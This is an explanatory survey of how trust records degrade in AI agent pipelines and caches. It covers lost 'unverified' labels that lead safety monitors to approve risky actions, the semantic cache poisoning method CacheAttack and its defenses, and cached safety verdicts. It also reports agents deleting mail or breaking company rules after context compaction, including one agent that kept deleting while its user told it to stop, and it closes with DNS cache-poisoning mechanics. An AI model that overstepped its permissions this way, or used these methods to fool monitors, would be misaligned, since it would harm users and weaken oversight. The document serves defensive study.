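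The filter on retrieved memories did withhold some, but usually wrongly. It asked a model whether each memory seemed trustworthy, and it withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of the questions. Bhowmik and an outside reviewer examined 50 of these decisions and found only two justified. Of the other 48, 26 removed something relevant to the question, but only three of those turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Such errors would barely change an accuracy score, though a user might care that the agent had ignored relevant information it had stored.

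A screen that checked whole turns before the agent saved anything was much less prone to overblocking, and blocked only 0.4% of them. Bhowmik thinks the filter did worse because it received only a short extracted note, without the question or the conversation behind it. Giving it both might help, if the system has kept the original conversation.

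## Summaries that drop the word "unverified"

A trust record can become false without an attacker or an obvious malfunction in any component. Suppose the online shop divides its work among several agents. A customer asks for a $480 refund, and the planning agent records the refund as authorized but unverified. A second agent summarizes the note, and a memory step shortens it again. The monitor then reads only that the refund is authorized, so it approves the payment.

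Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, calls this verification-status laundering. The claim survives, but the record of whether anyone has checked it is lost. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar loss in other handoffs between agents. For instance, a plan may not show how doubtful a choice was, so the next agent may treat that choice as settled.

### One claim with and without its label

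Hu wrote 40 risky actions, such as issuing that refund or giving a contractor access to a dashboard, which a company should allow only with verified authorization. Another 16 were routine jobs that a monitor should approve anyway, such as adding a new employee to a shared calendar. Each action came with one of four notes:

- The first made no mention of authorization.
- The second read "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized".
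- The third kept only the words "this action is authorized".
- The fourth put the word "VERIFIED" before the same claim.

Eleven models acted as the monitor. Nine were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For these, Hu averaged the probability the model assigned to approving each action. The other two, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, run on their companies' servers, so Hu counted approvals in five sampled answers per action. The table shows approval of the risky actions for seven of the eleven.

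| Monitor | No claim | Labeled unverified | Label removed | Labeled verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 50% | 88% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 48% | over 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | over 99% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For the first five models, dropping the "unverified" label greatly increased approvals, and a bare claim of authorization led to nearly as many approvals as a verified one. But part of the increase comes from the model's ordinary willingness to approve. Qwen2.5-14B approved 75% of the risky actions when the note didn't mention authorization. The label lowered its approval rate far below that level, and the bare claim raised it by only 22 or 23 points.

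The "unverified" label did little to stop Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B from approving actions. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of actions when there was no claim of authorization and 99% when there was a claim labeled unverified, so it apparently treated any mention of authorization as permission. Preserving the label perfectly wouldn't help if this model were the monitor.

The third note also leaves out who made the claim. In a separate test, Hu kept that information but replaced "unverified" with "requester-reported". A compressed version of Qwen2.5-14B then approved 87% of the risky actions, compared with 16% for "unverified". Naming the source is therefore a poor substitute for saying that nobody has checked the claim. An explicit warning reduced approval to zero on all three models tested.

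Hu wrote the actions, so two outside collections of test cases provide useful further evidence that unsupported claims raise acceptance. Across nine open-weight models, adding a supervisor's reported approval raised acceptance of harmful requests in WildGuard from 16% to 30%, and of unsafe tool calls in ATBench from 53% to 74%. When the approval was labeled "unverified", acceptance was 23% and 63%, still higher than with no claim.

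### Where the label disappears

Hu tested how often ordinary software loses the label "unverified" by having five models summarize notes and five compress them for storage in memory. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, judged whether each output kept the label's meaning, even without the exact word. The summarizers lost the meaning in 10% to 13% of 60 notes, depending on the judge, and the smallest model accounted for nearly all those losses. The memory compressors lost it in 36% to 90% of their notes.

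Llama-3.1-8B was among the best summarizers, with no losses in 12 notes, but it was the worst memory compressor, with losses in 90% of 50. So the task matters as well as the model's ability. A memory entry is meant to be short and reusable, so words that seem to describe the conversation rather than the fact are easy to cut.

How often this matters also depends on what the system reads. In *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), lost hedges or attributions accounted for 55% of the faults in memory entries from conversational hearsay but only 7% in those from business email, where the main problem was invented or inferred content. The shop's agent would probably have more trouble with a chat in which an employee says "I think the manager agreed" than with an invoice.

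Hu then combined the steps. A small Qwen model summarized each note, a larger one compressed it for memory, and one of three monitors made the decision. With the label intact, the monitors approved 0% to 5% of the risky actions. After the summary and memory steps, they approved 57% to 81%. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the three monitors, approved only 4% of labeled actions here, compared with 50% in the first experiment, so its caution evidently depends on details of the setup.

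But the label had also made the monitors refuse 47% to 100% of the safe actions, and after the two steps they refused none. The monitors distinguished poorly between risky and safe actions in both conditions, rejecting almost everything when the word "unverified" was present and approving most things when it wasn't. A company that preserved the label would have prevented most of the bad approvals, but its employees would soon have looked for ways around the monitor.

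The two steps removed the verification status from 15 of the 40 risky notes. Only 4 of those 15 kept the claim of authorization, and the other 11 kept little more than the requested action. The remaining 25 notes still had some wording about verification, and Hu's totals imply that the monitors approved 50% to 79% of those as well.

A better summarizer didn't solve this. When Hu replaced the small Qwen model with Llama-3.1-8B, 98% of notes kept the wording about the status, up from 59%, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The drop of about ten points in approvals could be due to chance. Hu points to sentences that say the action "is authorized and within policy" before mentioning that verification is not available. In another test without the memory step, the same summarizer raised approval by only 6 points, so compressing the summary for memory may cause much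 of the harm.

Hu also told six open-weight monitors to count authorization only if somebody had verified it, and otherwise to refuse or escalate. This removed the effect of losing the label on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. On Qwen2.5-1.5B the effect grew, and Llama-3.1-8B began refusing many safe requests even when their authorization was marked as verified.

### Tests on stronger models

Hu's open-weight models are small by current standards, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. Results for larger and newer models vary. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models false, unsigned claims and recorded whether they chose the action each claim was supposed to justify. Claude Sonnet 5 never did, Nemotron 3 Super did in 50% of cases, and Llama 4 Maverick did in 98%. A strong model can therefore refuse to act on an unsigned claim, but a buyer can't assume that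 every recent model will.

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested how the wording of a memory affects an agent that grants access to company systems. When the memory falsely stated, without hedging, that a user was an administrator, Claude Sonnet 4.6 granted 81% of requests. When it said the user was "probably" an administrator, Sonnet granted none. But "reportedly" had no effect on Sonnet or three of the other four models in the main test. All four granted 81% of requests, as they did for the unhedged statement. GPT-5.4, tested separately, was much better at discounting hearsay.

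A careful model can still go wrong if the memory software turns "probably" into a plain fact. Kwon tried five phrasings of a hedged remark, and two commercial memory products, mem0 and LangMem, both stored every one as fact. In another test, the user had been an administrator but had lost the role in a conversation that the agent never saw. Both products had stored the promotion as a confident statement with no sign that it might be out of date. The rewriting had removed the wording that might have made Sonnet doubt the record, and Sonnet granted every request that exceeded the user's real permissions.

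Leading models also lose safety information during compaction, the step that replaces a full context window with a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, even though the models were instructed to keep constraints in the summary. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

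In real sessions with users, the summaries omitted 6% of requirements about what to build but 37% of instructions about what not to touch. The agent can often recover build requirements from its own files, while a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. However, Salle and colleagues couldn't attribute the cheating they saw to the lost rules, because it had started before the first compaction.

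Other experiments do connect the loss to harmful actions. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven recent models a company rule and later asked them to break it. None did while the rule was in context, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of cases. In a separate analysis of five of the models, they never broke the rule when the summary kept it, but did in 38% of cases when the summary dropped it. Gemini-3.5-flash and GLM-5.1 retained nearly all the rules through ordinary compaction, so the loss isn't inevitable.

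Something similar happened in February 2026, when Summer Yue asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and told it not to act without permission. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Yue explains that the large inbox triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. It kept deleting mail while Yue repeatedly told it to stop.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted mail without permission in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13.

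None of these experiments repeats Hu's whole pipeline with leading models in every role, and even stronger models have since appeared. The evidence suggests better models lose less information and are more skeptical, but the improvement varies too much between models of similar strength for a company to rely on it.

### Keeping the status out of the summary

One possible fix is to write the status in a form that summarizers are more likely to keep. In Kwon's *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), two Claude models compressed the same claims with the source and certainty either in labeled fields or in brackets after the sentence. Haiku 4.5 kept the status in 30% of cases with fields and 14% with brackets, while Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56% and 41%. Fields had almost the same advantage when the test was repeated with Haiku on 60 new claims. The summaries were very tight, but Haiku lost most of the labels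 even with fields.

In Hu's results, structured data alone didn't reliably preserve the status. Qwen2.5-7B kept the status in 85% to 88% of summaries when it was a field in JSON, a common format for structured data, compared with 20% to 25% when it was in ordinary prose. Llama-3.1-8B kept it every time when it was in prose, but only 10% of the time when it was a JSON field. A developer who tested only one of these models would choose the wrong format for the other.

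The safer design is to store the status separately, where the summarizer can't rewrite it. Wang and colleagues did this with users' instructions, using a separate program to extract them from the conversation and attach them to the finished summary. More than 90% of the instructions survived, compared with an average of 17% when the summarizer had to keep them. The extractor is also a language model and can miss an instruction, but it doesn't also have to summarize the whole task.

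Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested which parts of the status matter. In their tasks, a reviewer correctly noticed that an approval was missing, but the handoff often described it as a formality. An agent that read 64 such handoffs took a forbidden action in 85% of trials. When they restored four facts (that the agent must stop, which approval was missing, who could give it, and what to do meanwhile), the rate fell to zero. It was 7% when they left out the instruction to stop, but still zero when they left out any one of the other three facts.

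In another version, Sun and colleagues left the handoffs damaged and told the agent to check for authorization before acting. This also worked well, reducing forbidden actions to 1.6%. But the damaged handoff remained, so another agent without that prompt could still read it and go ahead. For the shop, a field such as "refund blocked until a manager approves" would be safer than a general reminder to be careful, as long as the payment tool reads the field directly.

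### Signed tokens between agents

The payment tool also needs a way to verify that the field is genuine. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested a design in which the agent that acts doesn't rely on another agent's statement that a task is approved. A Supervisor passes each task to a Researcher, which gathers information, then to a Validator, which approves or rejects it, and finally to an Executor, which can change a database.

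When the Validator approves a task, it issues a token, a small piece of data that names the task and what the approval covers. The token also contains a single-use number and a signature computed with a secret key. The Executor checks that the signature is valid and that the token is unused and matches the task. It then looks up the requested action in a separate policy, and runs the action only if the token passes and the policy allows it.

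Here, a task without a token can't run, even if a summary confidently describes it as authorized, so the system fails closed when information goes missing. A summarizer can't create a valid token by leaving out a word, whereas in Hu's pipeline a note without a label usually led to approval.

Safin and colleagues used 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and a database of headers from 1,000 emails. They ran every task three times with a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model. In the main attack, they replaced the Validator with a program that approved everything. Every unsafe task ran when the Executor had no protection, and none ran when it checked both the token and the policy. All 36 safe tasks still ran each time.

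The attacker in this test also had the signing key and could produce valid tokens. The signature therefore showed only that the token came from someone with the key, not that the action was permissible. In a further run of the 60 tasks, checking only the token gave no protection, while checking only the policy stopped every unsafe action, so the entire reduction from 100% to 0% came from the policy.

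Tokens should still stop an attacker who doesn't have the key, and one who tries to reuse an old approval. Safin and colleagues didn't test either case, so the argument for tokens rests on well-established cryptography instead of their results. Their signature method, HMAC, uses the same key to create and check a signature, so a thief could steal it from the Executor as well as the Validator. Signing with a private key and checking with a public one, as in ETDI, would mean the Executor had no signing key to steal, but it wouldn't help if the attacker controlled the Validator.

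The policy's perfect score also needs caution. One version copied the labels that the researchers used to grade the results. They wrote the other version by hand without using the labels, and it matched all 60, but they had also written the tasks. A real policy will have gaps and will go stale unless someone maintains it. The tested policy also checked only the type of action and what the action could reach. Such a rule could stop the shop's agent from exporting its customer list, but it couldn't determine whether this customer was owed $480.

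For that, the Executor would need to consult the order or the manager's actual decision. Such a source helped Kwon's access agent. When the agent had only a memory, an instruction to distrust it made all five models escalate every request, even when the memory was correct. The three models tested with a reliable staff directory made the right decision every time. A token can also become outdated after the Validator signs it, a gap that commit-time authorization narrows.

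In a second attack, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval. The forgery didn't lead the Validator to approve any unsafe tasks, but it did cause it to block 49% of the safe ones. Safin and colleagues then added an Observer, another model call that removed claims of prior approval before the Validator read the text. False blocks fell to 7%. The Validator also approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy stopped those tasks.

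The Observer suggests an alternative to preserving the "unverified" label. The system could remove any claim of authorization that nobody has checked and leave the decision to the token and the policy. This would have been much better than a label for Qwen2.5-3B, but worse for Qwen2.5-14B unless a separate check backed up the model. The forged approvals in Safin and colleagues' test were very obvious, so the Observer might miss one worded more casually.

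A system can make a stolen key less useful by requiring more than one signature. Zhu and colleagues define the authority cut as the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise. It is one if any signer can approve an action alone, and two if two of three must agree. In their tests with invalid proofs, Nemotron requested protected actions in 52% of cases and Llama in 54%, but the tool that checked the signatures carried out none of them. A false claim with enough valid signatures still got through.

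The calculation assumes that each signer keeps its own key and that honest signers don't endorse false claims without evidence. Laundering undermines the second assumption. If two honest agents read the same summary that lists the refund as authorized, both may sign, and the attacker doesn't need to compromise either. A second signature adds protection only if the second signer checks the original approval instead of the summary.

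## Reused answers and reused safety verdicts

An agent that acts on a bad summary still runs a model, which may detect the problem. A cache can return an answer without running the model at all. Running a large model for every request is expensive, so many services store answers and reuse them when another customer asks the same thing. The first answer may have passed every check, and later customers receive it on that basis, which makes the stored answer a trust record.

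The simplest kind of cache reuses an answer only if the new question matches the old one exactly. People rarely phrase a question the same way twice, so this saves little. A semantic cache also reuses an answer when the new question has a similar meaning. An embedding model turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cache compares these lists. If their similarity reaches a set threshold, the cache returns the stored answer. Otherwise, the language model writes a new answer and the cache stores it.

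Suppose a customer asks the online shop, "Can I return an unopened kettle after three weeks?" The agent correctly says yes, and the cache stores the answer. Two more questions arrive:

| New question | Similarity (invented) | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can I return an opened kettle after three weeks? | 0.96 | No |
| I bought a kettle three weeks ago and it's still sealed. Is it too late to send it back? | 0.88 | It can go back |

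With a threshold of 0.85, both customers are told they can return the kettle. Raising the threshold to 0.90 makes the result worse, because the cache now rejects the question it could have answered correctly and still accepts the other one. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, note that no threshold can separate such a pair. They add that such pairs are common in practice, because a small added condition can change the answer while barely changing the embedding.

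### CacheAttack

An attacker can produce such mismatches on purpose. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes CacheAttack, an attack on services whose customers share one semantic cache. The attacker is an ordinary customer who can send questions and read the replies, but can't edit the cache and doesn't know its embedding model or threshold. The victim is another customer who asks a normal question.

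The attacker sends a request that will produce a harmful answer, with extra text that makes its embedding similar to that of a question the victim is expected to ask. The model answers, and the cache stores the result. When the victim asks the normal question, the cache finds a match and returns the attacker's answer. An automated search finds the extra text, mostly by testing candidates on a public embedding model.

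This is possible because embeddings, unlike cryptographic hashes, have to be similar for similar questions, or the cache would save nothing. Zhang and colleagues also derive a lower limit on errors that applies even without an attacker:

share of hits that are wrong ≥ 1 − (share of questions a stored answer fits) / (share of questions that hit)

If 30% of all questions hit the cache but only 24% of all questions have a stored answer that fits, at least a fifth of the hits are wrong.

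In tests with 50 ordinary questions and the open-source cache GPTCache, the practical version of the attack made the cache return the planted entry 83% of the time, and the reply showed the intended harmful behavior 77% of the time. The cache returned the planted entry 78% of the time on Amazon's Bedrock and 87% on Microsoft's Azure. Keeping the embedding model secret helps only partly, because hit rates still ranged from 50% to 87% when the attacker developed the attack on a different model from the one in the cache.

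The effect on agents was larger, because their caches can store tool calls as well as text. Under attack, the agent chose the right tool 8.7% of the time, down from 93.2%, and gave a correct final answer 3.2% of the time, down from 87.0%. In a separate demonstration, an attacker planted an answer containing an order to sell 5,000 shares. A victim then asked a harmless question about market news, and the agent placed the order from the victim's account. Without the attack, the agent gave cautious advice and made no trades.

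An input detector would check only the victim's harmless question. A monitor could still stop the sale if it reviewed tool calls after the cache returned them. But some designs return a stored tool result without running the tool again, so the monitor would have no call to review.

The experiments targeted the exact questions that the victims then asked. A real attacker has to guess what victims will ask, which is easy for a shop's return policy and harder for an unusual request. If the cache already holds a correct answer, it will probably return that answer to the attacker and store nothing new. The attacker may then have to wait for the correct entry to expire, as with forged entries in domain name caches. A long TTL therefore gives attackers fewer chances to plant an answer, but it keeps a planted answer in use for longer.

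### LaCache's check on the answer

*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the stored answer instead of the question, because an attacker can word a question freely but can't control how the model would answer the victim. When LaCache finds a matching question, it has a model write the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer. It compares their embedding with that of the stored answer's first 20 tokens, and returns the stored answer only if the two are similar enough. Otherwise, the model finishes the fresh answer.

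The table shows how often the cache returned a planted answer, counting only attacks in which the model had produced the harmful text. The perplexity filter rejects questions that a language model rates as improbable, and the AI judge is meant to detect malicious questions.

| What the attacker stores | No defense | Perplexity filter | AI judge | LaCache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated question with added text, as in CacheAttack | 80% | 65% | 1% | 0% |
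| The victim's question plus text for the model to print | 91% | 87% | 47% | 4% |
| The victim's question plus an order to ignore it | 95% | 93% | 44% | 1% |
| The victim's question plus false background | 97% | 97% | 87% | 14% |

LaCache also rejected about 7% of the harmless matches that an ordinary cache would have used. Each check took 68.6 milliseconds, or 50.0 when a small separate model wrote the opening. This delay affects only questions that match a cached entry. Liang and colleagues estimate that a service keeps 73% to 97% of the savings from caching. However, LaCache can cost slightly more than no cache when answers are very short and few questions match.

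The check works best when the harmful answer begins differently from the genuine one. An attacker who told the model to answer properly first and then add the harmful text succeeded in 17% of attempts. In 29 of the 34 successes, the reply gave the genuine answer before the harmful text, often contradicting itself. Liang and colleagues argue that this makes the answer implausible. A person might notice, but an agent that runs a tool call at the end of a reply probably wouldn't. Liang and colleagues didn't test tool calls.

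Small factual changes are a more serious problem. In one of the paper's examples, the stored answer gives Sydney as the capital of Australia and scores 0.82 for similarity to the opening of the correct answer. The main tests with the same models accepted any score of 0.70 or higher, so LaCache would apparently have returned the wrong capital. Liang and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover subtle misinformation. For the shop, an answer with one wrong digit in a bank account number could cause more harm than an obviously malicious one.

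*Similarity Is Not Validity*, from the group behind CacheAttack, examines the stored question again, but in more detail. The cache prepares shortened versions of each question when it stores the answer. If a shortened version matches the new question better than the full one does, the omitted part may be the attacker's addition. The cache rejects the entry if that part also seems to have influenced the answer. This blocked 82% to 98% of planted entries at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and added at most 0.11 milliseconds per match.

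The method assumes that the stored question contains everything the attacker wrote, which suits a chatbot better than an agent. If the shop's agent reads a malicious email while answering an employee, the harmful text may influence the answer without appearing in the employee's question. The cache would then have nothing suspicious to remove.

A model can also compare the old and new situations directly. *Beyond Query Similarity* (2026) describes SafeCache, which gives a verifier both questions, their contexts and the stored answer. The cache reuses the answer only if the verifier replies with exactly "VALID". An uncertain or garbled reply, or a failed call, leads to a fresh answer, so the system fails closed. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) avoids the delay of verification by running a similar judge in the background. In that role, Claude Opus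 4.5 agreed with human decisions on 99 of 100 borderline pairs. This is encouraging for accidental mismatches, but the sample didn't test the judge against attackers.

### Caching the safety judge's decisions

Safety checks can use caches too. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a program that reviews an agent's actions before they run and decides whether to allow them, warn about them, block them or send them for review. Fixed rules settle most cases, and an optional AI judge handles ambiguous ones. The program caches the judge's verdicts and limits how many it keeps and for how long. A flood of new entries could push out old verdicts, but the judge would only have to decide those cases again. The age limit matters more for safety because it determines how long a wrong verdict can remain in use.

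The cache key is a SHA-256 hash of the action and the context given to the judge. Even a similar action gets a different key, so an attacker can't use CacheAttack's method. But a verdict may depend on facts that aren't in the hashed text.

| What has changed since the verdict | Does the key change? |
|---|---|
| The command or its arguments | Yes |
| The conversation given to the judge | Yes |
| A script that the command runs | Only if the context includes the script |
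| The owner of a web address in the command | No |
| The user's permissions | Only if the context states them |
| The company's policy, or the model acting as judge | Not unless the key also includes a version number |

If the judge had approved sending data to the domain on Salesforce's allowlist before its registration lapsed, the same request could have reused that approval until the cache entry expired. AgentTrust sends an action for review if it can't reach the judge, but this doesn't help when the verdict is cached, because AgentTrust doesn't call the judge then.

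Verdicts also carry over when the key has changed. If less than 20% of the context is new and all the new text is at the end, AgentTrust gives the judge only that text, the proposed action and a summary of the previous verdict, with instructions not to analyze the earlier material again. Suppose the shop's agent reads a stranger's email about a new delivery website, and the judge finds nothing wrong because the agent is only reading. If the agent later tries to send a customer's address to that website, the judge may see the summary instead of the email. AgentTrust then saves the new verdict under a hash of the whole context, although the judge read only part of it.

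In Yang's simulation of long sessions, 88.6% of 5,000 evaluations used this shortcut, and estimated token use fell by 87%. No evaluation exactly repeated an earlier one, because every turn added new text. The simulation never called a model, so it doesn't show whether the shortcut makes verdicts less accurate.

Nobody appears to have published measurements of attacks on caches of safety verdicts. The nearest evidence is about how accurate reused verdicts are. Yang's second *AgentTrust* paper (2026) tested reusing the verdict on the most similar earlier action. On 98 actions whose safety depended on their purpose, the reused verdict was right about 58% of the time, roughly the same as always guessing the more common verdict. Accuracy stayed below 95% even when the system accepted only the closest matches. Even an exact match on the command isn't enough, because an engineer fixing a fault and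 a thief stealing credentials can use the same command to read a stored password.

Yang therefore gives similar past cases to the judge as evidence and has it decide again. Saving every past verdict barely helped. When the system saved only verdicts that two judges agreed on, accuracy on these actions rose from 70% to 84%. The company still pays for a judge each time, and two judges can make the same mistake.

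A verdict can also go stale quickly without an attacker. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, simulated five self-adjusting systems, such as a sensor network and a job scheduler. Eight steps after a correct approval, the approved action was no longer acceptable in 3.4% to 24.7% of cases, depending on the system. They studied the delay between approval and action, not cached verdicts, but reusing a verdict creates the same problem, usually with a longer delay.

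Their remedy estimates a separate lifetime for each approval, up to a fixed maximum:

lifetime in steps = distance from the safety limit / recent change per step

If a network is allowed to lose up to 10% of its data packets, currently loses 6%, and its loss rate has recently changed by one percentage point per step, an approval lasts four steps. Setting time limits this way reduced expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. In the one system where Shraga and colleagues compared performance, this method did not reduce performance, while a fixed age limit lowered the average score from −960 to −1,200. The formula only works for quantities that change fairly smoothly. A refund goes from owed to paid in one step, so the shop would have to check the order again.

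### What a narrower cache costs

Giving each customer a separate cache stops one customer's planted answer from reaching another. Zhang and colleagues expect this to reduce reuse and increase storage, but they didn't measure either effect. In the extreme case, if 1,000 customers each ask the same question once, a shared cache needs one model call and separate caches need 1,000. The shop could reduce these repeated calls by sharing only answers that its staff have reviewed, such as those about opening hours. Even with separate caches, an agent that reads a malicious email can put a bad answer in its own user's cache, much as it can poison its own memory.

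For refunds, share sales and other consequential actions, matching on an exact key is safer than matching on a similarity score. The key should include the user, the full action and the version of any record or policy the decision depends on. Each added field makes a match less likely, and AgentTrust's simulation suggests that a key covering the whole conversation may almost never match. In that case, the company might as well skip the cache and run the check every time.

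An answer screened before it is stored needs only one check, however many customers later receive it. But that check happens before anyone can know who will ask, what they will mean or what will have changed by then. Screening the answer again when the cache returns it adds a delay to every match. The delay ranges from a fraction of a millisecond for comparing parts of the stored question to 50 milliseconds or more for writing part of a new answer. If the stored answer contains a tool call, the monitor should review that call as if the model had just written it, which takes as much work as reviewing a new one.

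## Forged and revoked names in domain name caches

The Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses, has relied on shared caches with expiry times since the 1980s. Attackers have planted forged answers in these caches and kept genuine answers in use long after someone tried to withdraw them.

When the online shop's agent opens its courier's website at www.example.com, it depends on a resolver, a server that looks up names for many users. A resolver with nothing stored works down a chain of other servers:

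1. A root server refers it to the servers for .com.
2. A .com server refers it to the servers for example.com.
3. An example.com server gives it the address of www.example.com.

The referral in the second step is a delegation, a record in which the parent (.com) lists the servers that answer for the child (example.com). The resolver caches the delegation and the final address, each for its own TTL. If the TTL is 86,400 seconds, the resolver can answer every user's query for www.example.com from its cache for a day. For any other name under example.com, it uses the cached delegation to go straight to the third step.

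A cached delegation is a trust record that covers every name under the domain and every user of the resolver. DNS has no standard way to revoke it early. If the registry that runs .com deletes example.com, resolvers that have cached the delegation keep using it until it expires and they query .com again.

### Guessing the number on a reply

A resolver usually sends each question as a single packet, and an attacker can send back a forged reply with a false sender address. To catch forgeries, the resolver puts a 16-bit transaction ID on each question and accepts only a reply with the same ID. Most resolvers relied almost entirely on this ID until 2008, according to *DNS Cache Poisoning Like it's 2006* (Ben-Simhon and Klein, 2026).

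An attacker who can't see the resolver's traffic has to guess the ID. They ask the resolver for a name it hasn't stored, which makes it send out a question, and then try to get a correctly numbered forgery in before the genuine reply. There are 65,536 possible IDs, so

chance of winning a race = number of different guesses / 65,536

With 100 forged packets per race, the chance of winning is about 0.15%, so success takes about 655 races on average. After each lost race, the attacker has to wait, because the resolver caches the genuine answer and won't ask again until it expires. With a TTL of one day, the average wait for a success is 655 days, or nearly two years. With a TTL of five minutes, it is a little over two days. A long TTL made successful forgeries rarer but longer-lasting, as in a semantic cache.

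In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to avoid the wait. The attacker asks the resolver for a different invented name each time, such as 1.example.com and then 2.example.com. The cache has no answer for any of them, so a new race can start as soon as the last one ends. The forged reply contains a delegation that puts the attacker's server in charge of example.com, since a false address for a name nobody visits would gain the attacker nothing. If the resolver accepts the reply, the forged delegation replaces the cached one, and the resolver then asks the attacker's server for every name under the domain.

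Software makers responded by also randomizing the port, a number a computer uses to tell its connections apart. A reply now had to match both the transaction ID and the port the resolver had sent the question from, which gives 2^30 to 2^32 combinations. The table is based on 100 forged packets per race, and ten races a second once the attacker no longer has to wait.

| Situation | Possible combinations | Average number of races | Average time |
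|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2008, with one race a day | 65,536 | 655 | 655 days |
| Kaminsky's method | 65,536 | 655 | About 66 seconds |
| Kaminsky's method against random ports | 1.1 to 4.3 billion | 11 to 43 million | 12 to 50 days |

Random ports made the attack much harder, but still possible. The attacker would have to send a thousand forged packets a second for weeks, which a resolver's operator has a good chance of noticing. The defense also works only if nobody can predict the port and the transaction ID.

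### BIND 9's predictable numbers

BIND 9, from the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), is the most widely deployed open-source resolver software. It took both the port and the transaction ID from a random number generator that wasn't designed to resist prediction. Ben-Simhon and Klein showed that an outsider could observe enough of the generator's output to predict both for the resolver's next question. The attacker then needs only a few forged replies instead of a billion.

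In 14 baseline tests on three branches of BIND, each repeated 100 times, the attack poisoned the cache in 92% to 100% of attempts. With 10,000 uncached lookups a second competing for the generator's output, the most robust version of the attack still succeeded more than 94% of the time, although another version failed completely against the oldest branch. The forgeries used Kaminsky's idea of planting a record about which server to trust.

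Most of these tests used the researchers' own servers with default settings. The researchers also found five public resolvers that reported running BIND 9.20. One was too unreliable to test. They compared their predictions with the actual numbers on the other four, without sending any forgeries. The predictions were accurate enough for an attack on three of them. The fourth apparently sat behind a device that rewrote its port numbers.

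A real attacker also needs a network that lets out packets with false sender addresses. Ben-Simhon and Klein cite measurements that about 30% of the internet's independently run networks still allow this. The target domain must also lack DNSSEC, a system in which a domain's owner signs its records so that resolvers can detect forgeries. Between 82% and 95% of popular domains don't use DNSSEC, depending on their rank.

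Another BIND defense, DNS cookies, failed because of a short TTL. A resolver adds a secret value to its query, and a server that supports cookies returns it. Many servers don't support them, so BIND records which ones do and rejects replies from them that lack the right value. BIND 9.20 and 9.21 keep this record for only 60 seconds. Forgeries failed during that time, but once the record had expired, BIND accepted replies without cookies again, and the attack succeeded in all ten trials. Expiry usually makes a trust record safer, but BIND applied the cookie check only while this record lasted. Records that enable a check should last longer or fail closed when they expire.

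Ben-Simhon and Klein reported the flaw in August 2025. ISC's *Cache poisoning due to weak PRNG* (2025) rates it as high severity. On 22 October 2025, ISC released a fix, included in BIND 9.18.41, 9.20.15 and 9.21.14, that replaced the generator with a cryptographically stronger one. The fix makes the two numbers hard to guess again, but an attacker who guessed them could still plant a delegation for a whole domain.

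### Who may write about whom

In early DNS, a malicious server could answer a question about its own domain and attach a false record about somebody else's. Around 1997, resolvers began to apply the bailiwick rule, discarding any record outside the authority of the server they asked. For example, a server for .com can't supply a delegation for .net (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, *Ghost Domain Names*, 2012). Under a second rule, the credibility rule, resolvers rank records by source, and a new record can replace a cached one only if it ranks at least as high.

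The forged reply in Kaminsky's attack satisfied both rules because it appeared to come from example.com's own server and was about example.com. Restricting which records each server may supply helps only if the resolver can tell which server sent the reply.

Even when a reply comes from a genuine sender, it can be hard to set the right limits on how a resolver uses it. In *ISC has disclosed three vulnerabilities in BIND 9*, Kępień (2025) announced a second cache-poisoning flaw on the same day as the predictable numbers. A delegation often includes the addresses of the servers it names, which saves the resolver a lookup, but those servers can belong to a different domain. BIND put their addresses in its general cache, so an address from one domain's delegation could affect lookups for another.

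ISC's quick patch rejected such addresses unless the server's name fell within the delegated domain. Špaček (2026), in *Parent vs. Child-Centric Resolver Interoperability Testing*, reports that this broke lookups under .cd, the top-level domain of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Resolvers needed the rejected addresses because finding the servers for each of two domains required looking up the other first. Only about one delegation in a million has such a loop.

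BIND's newer design accepts these addresses but uses each one only for the delegation it came with. For example, the resolver can use an address that arrives with example.org's delegation to reach example.org's servers, but not for any other domain. This limit blocks this kind of poisoning without discarding addresses that some domains need.

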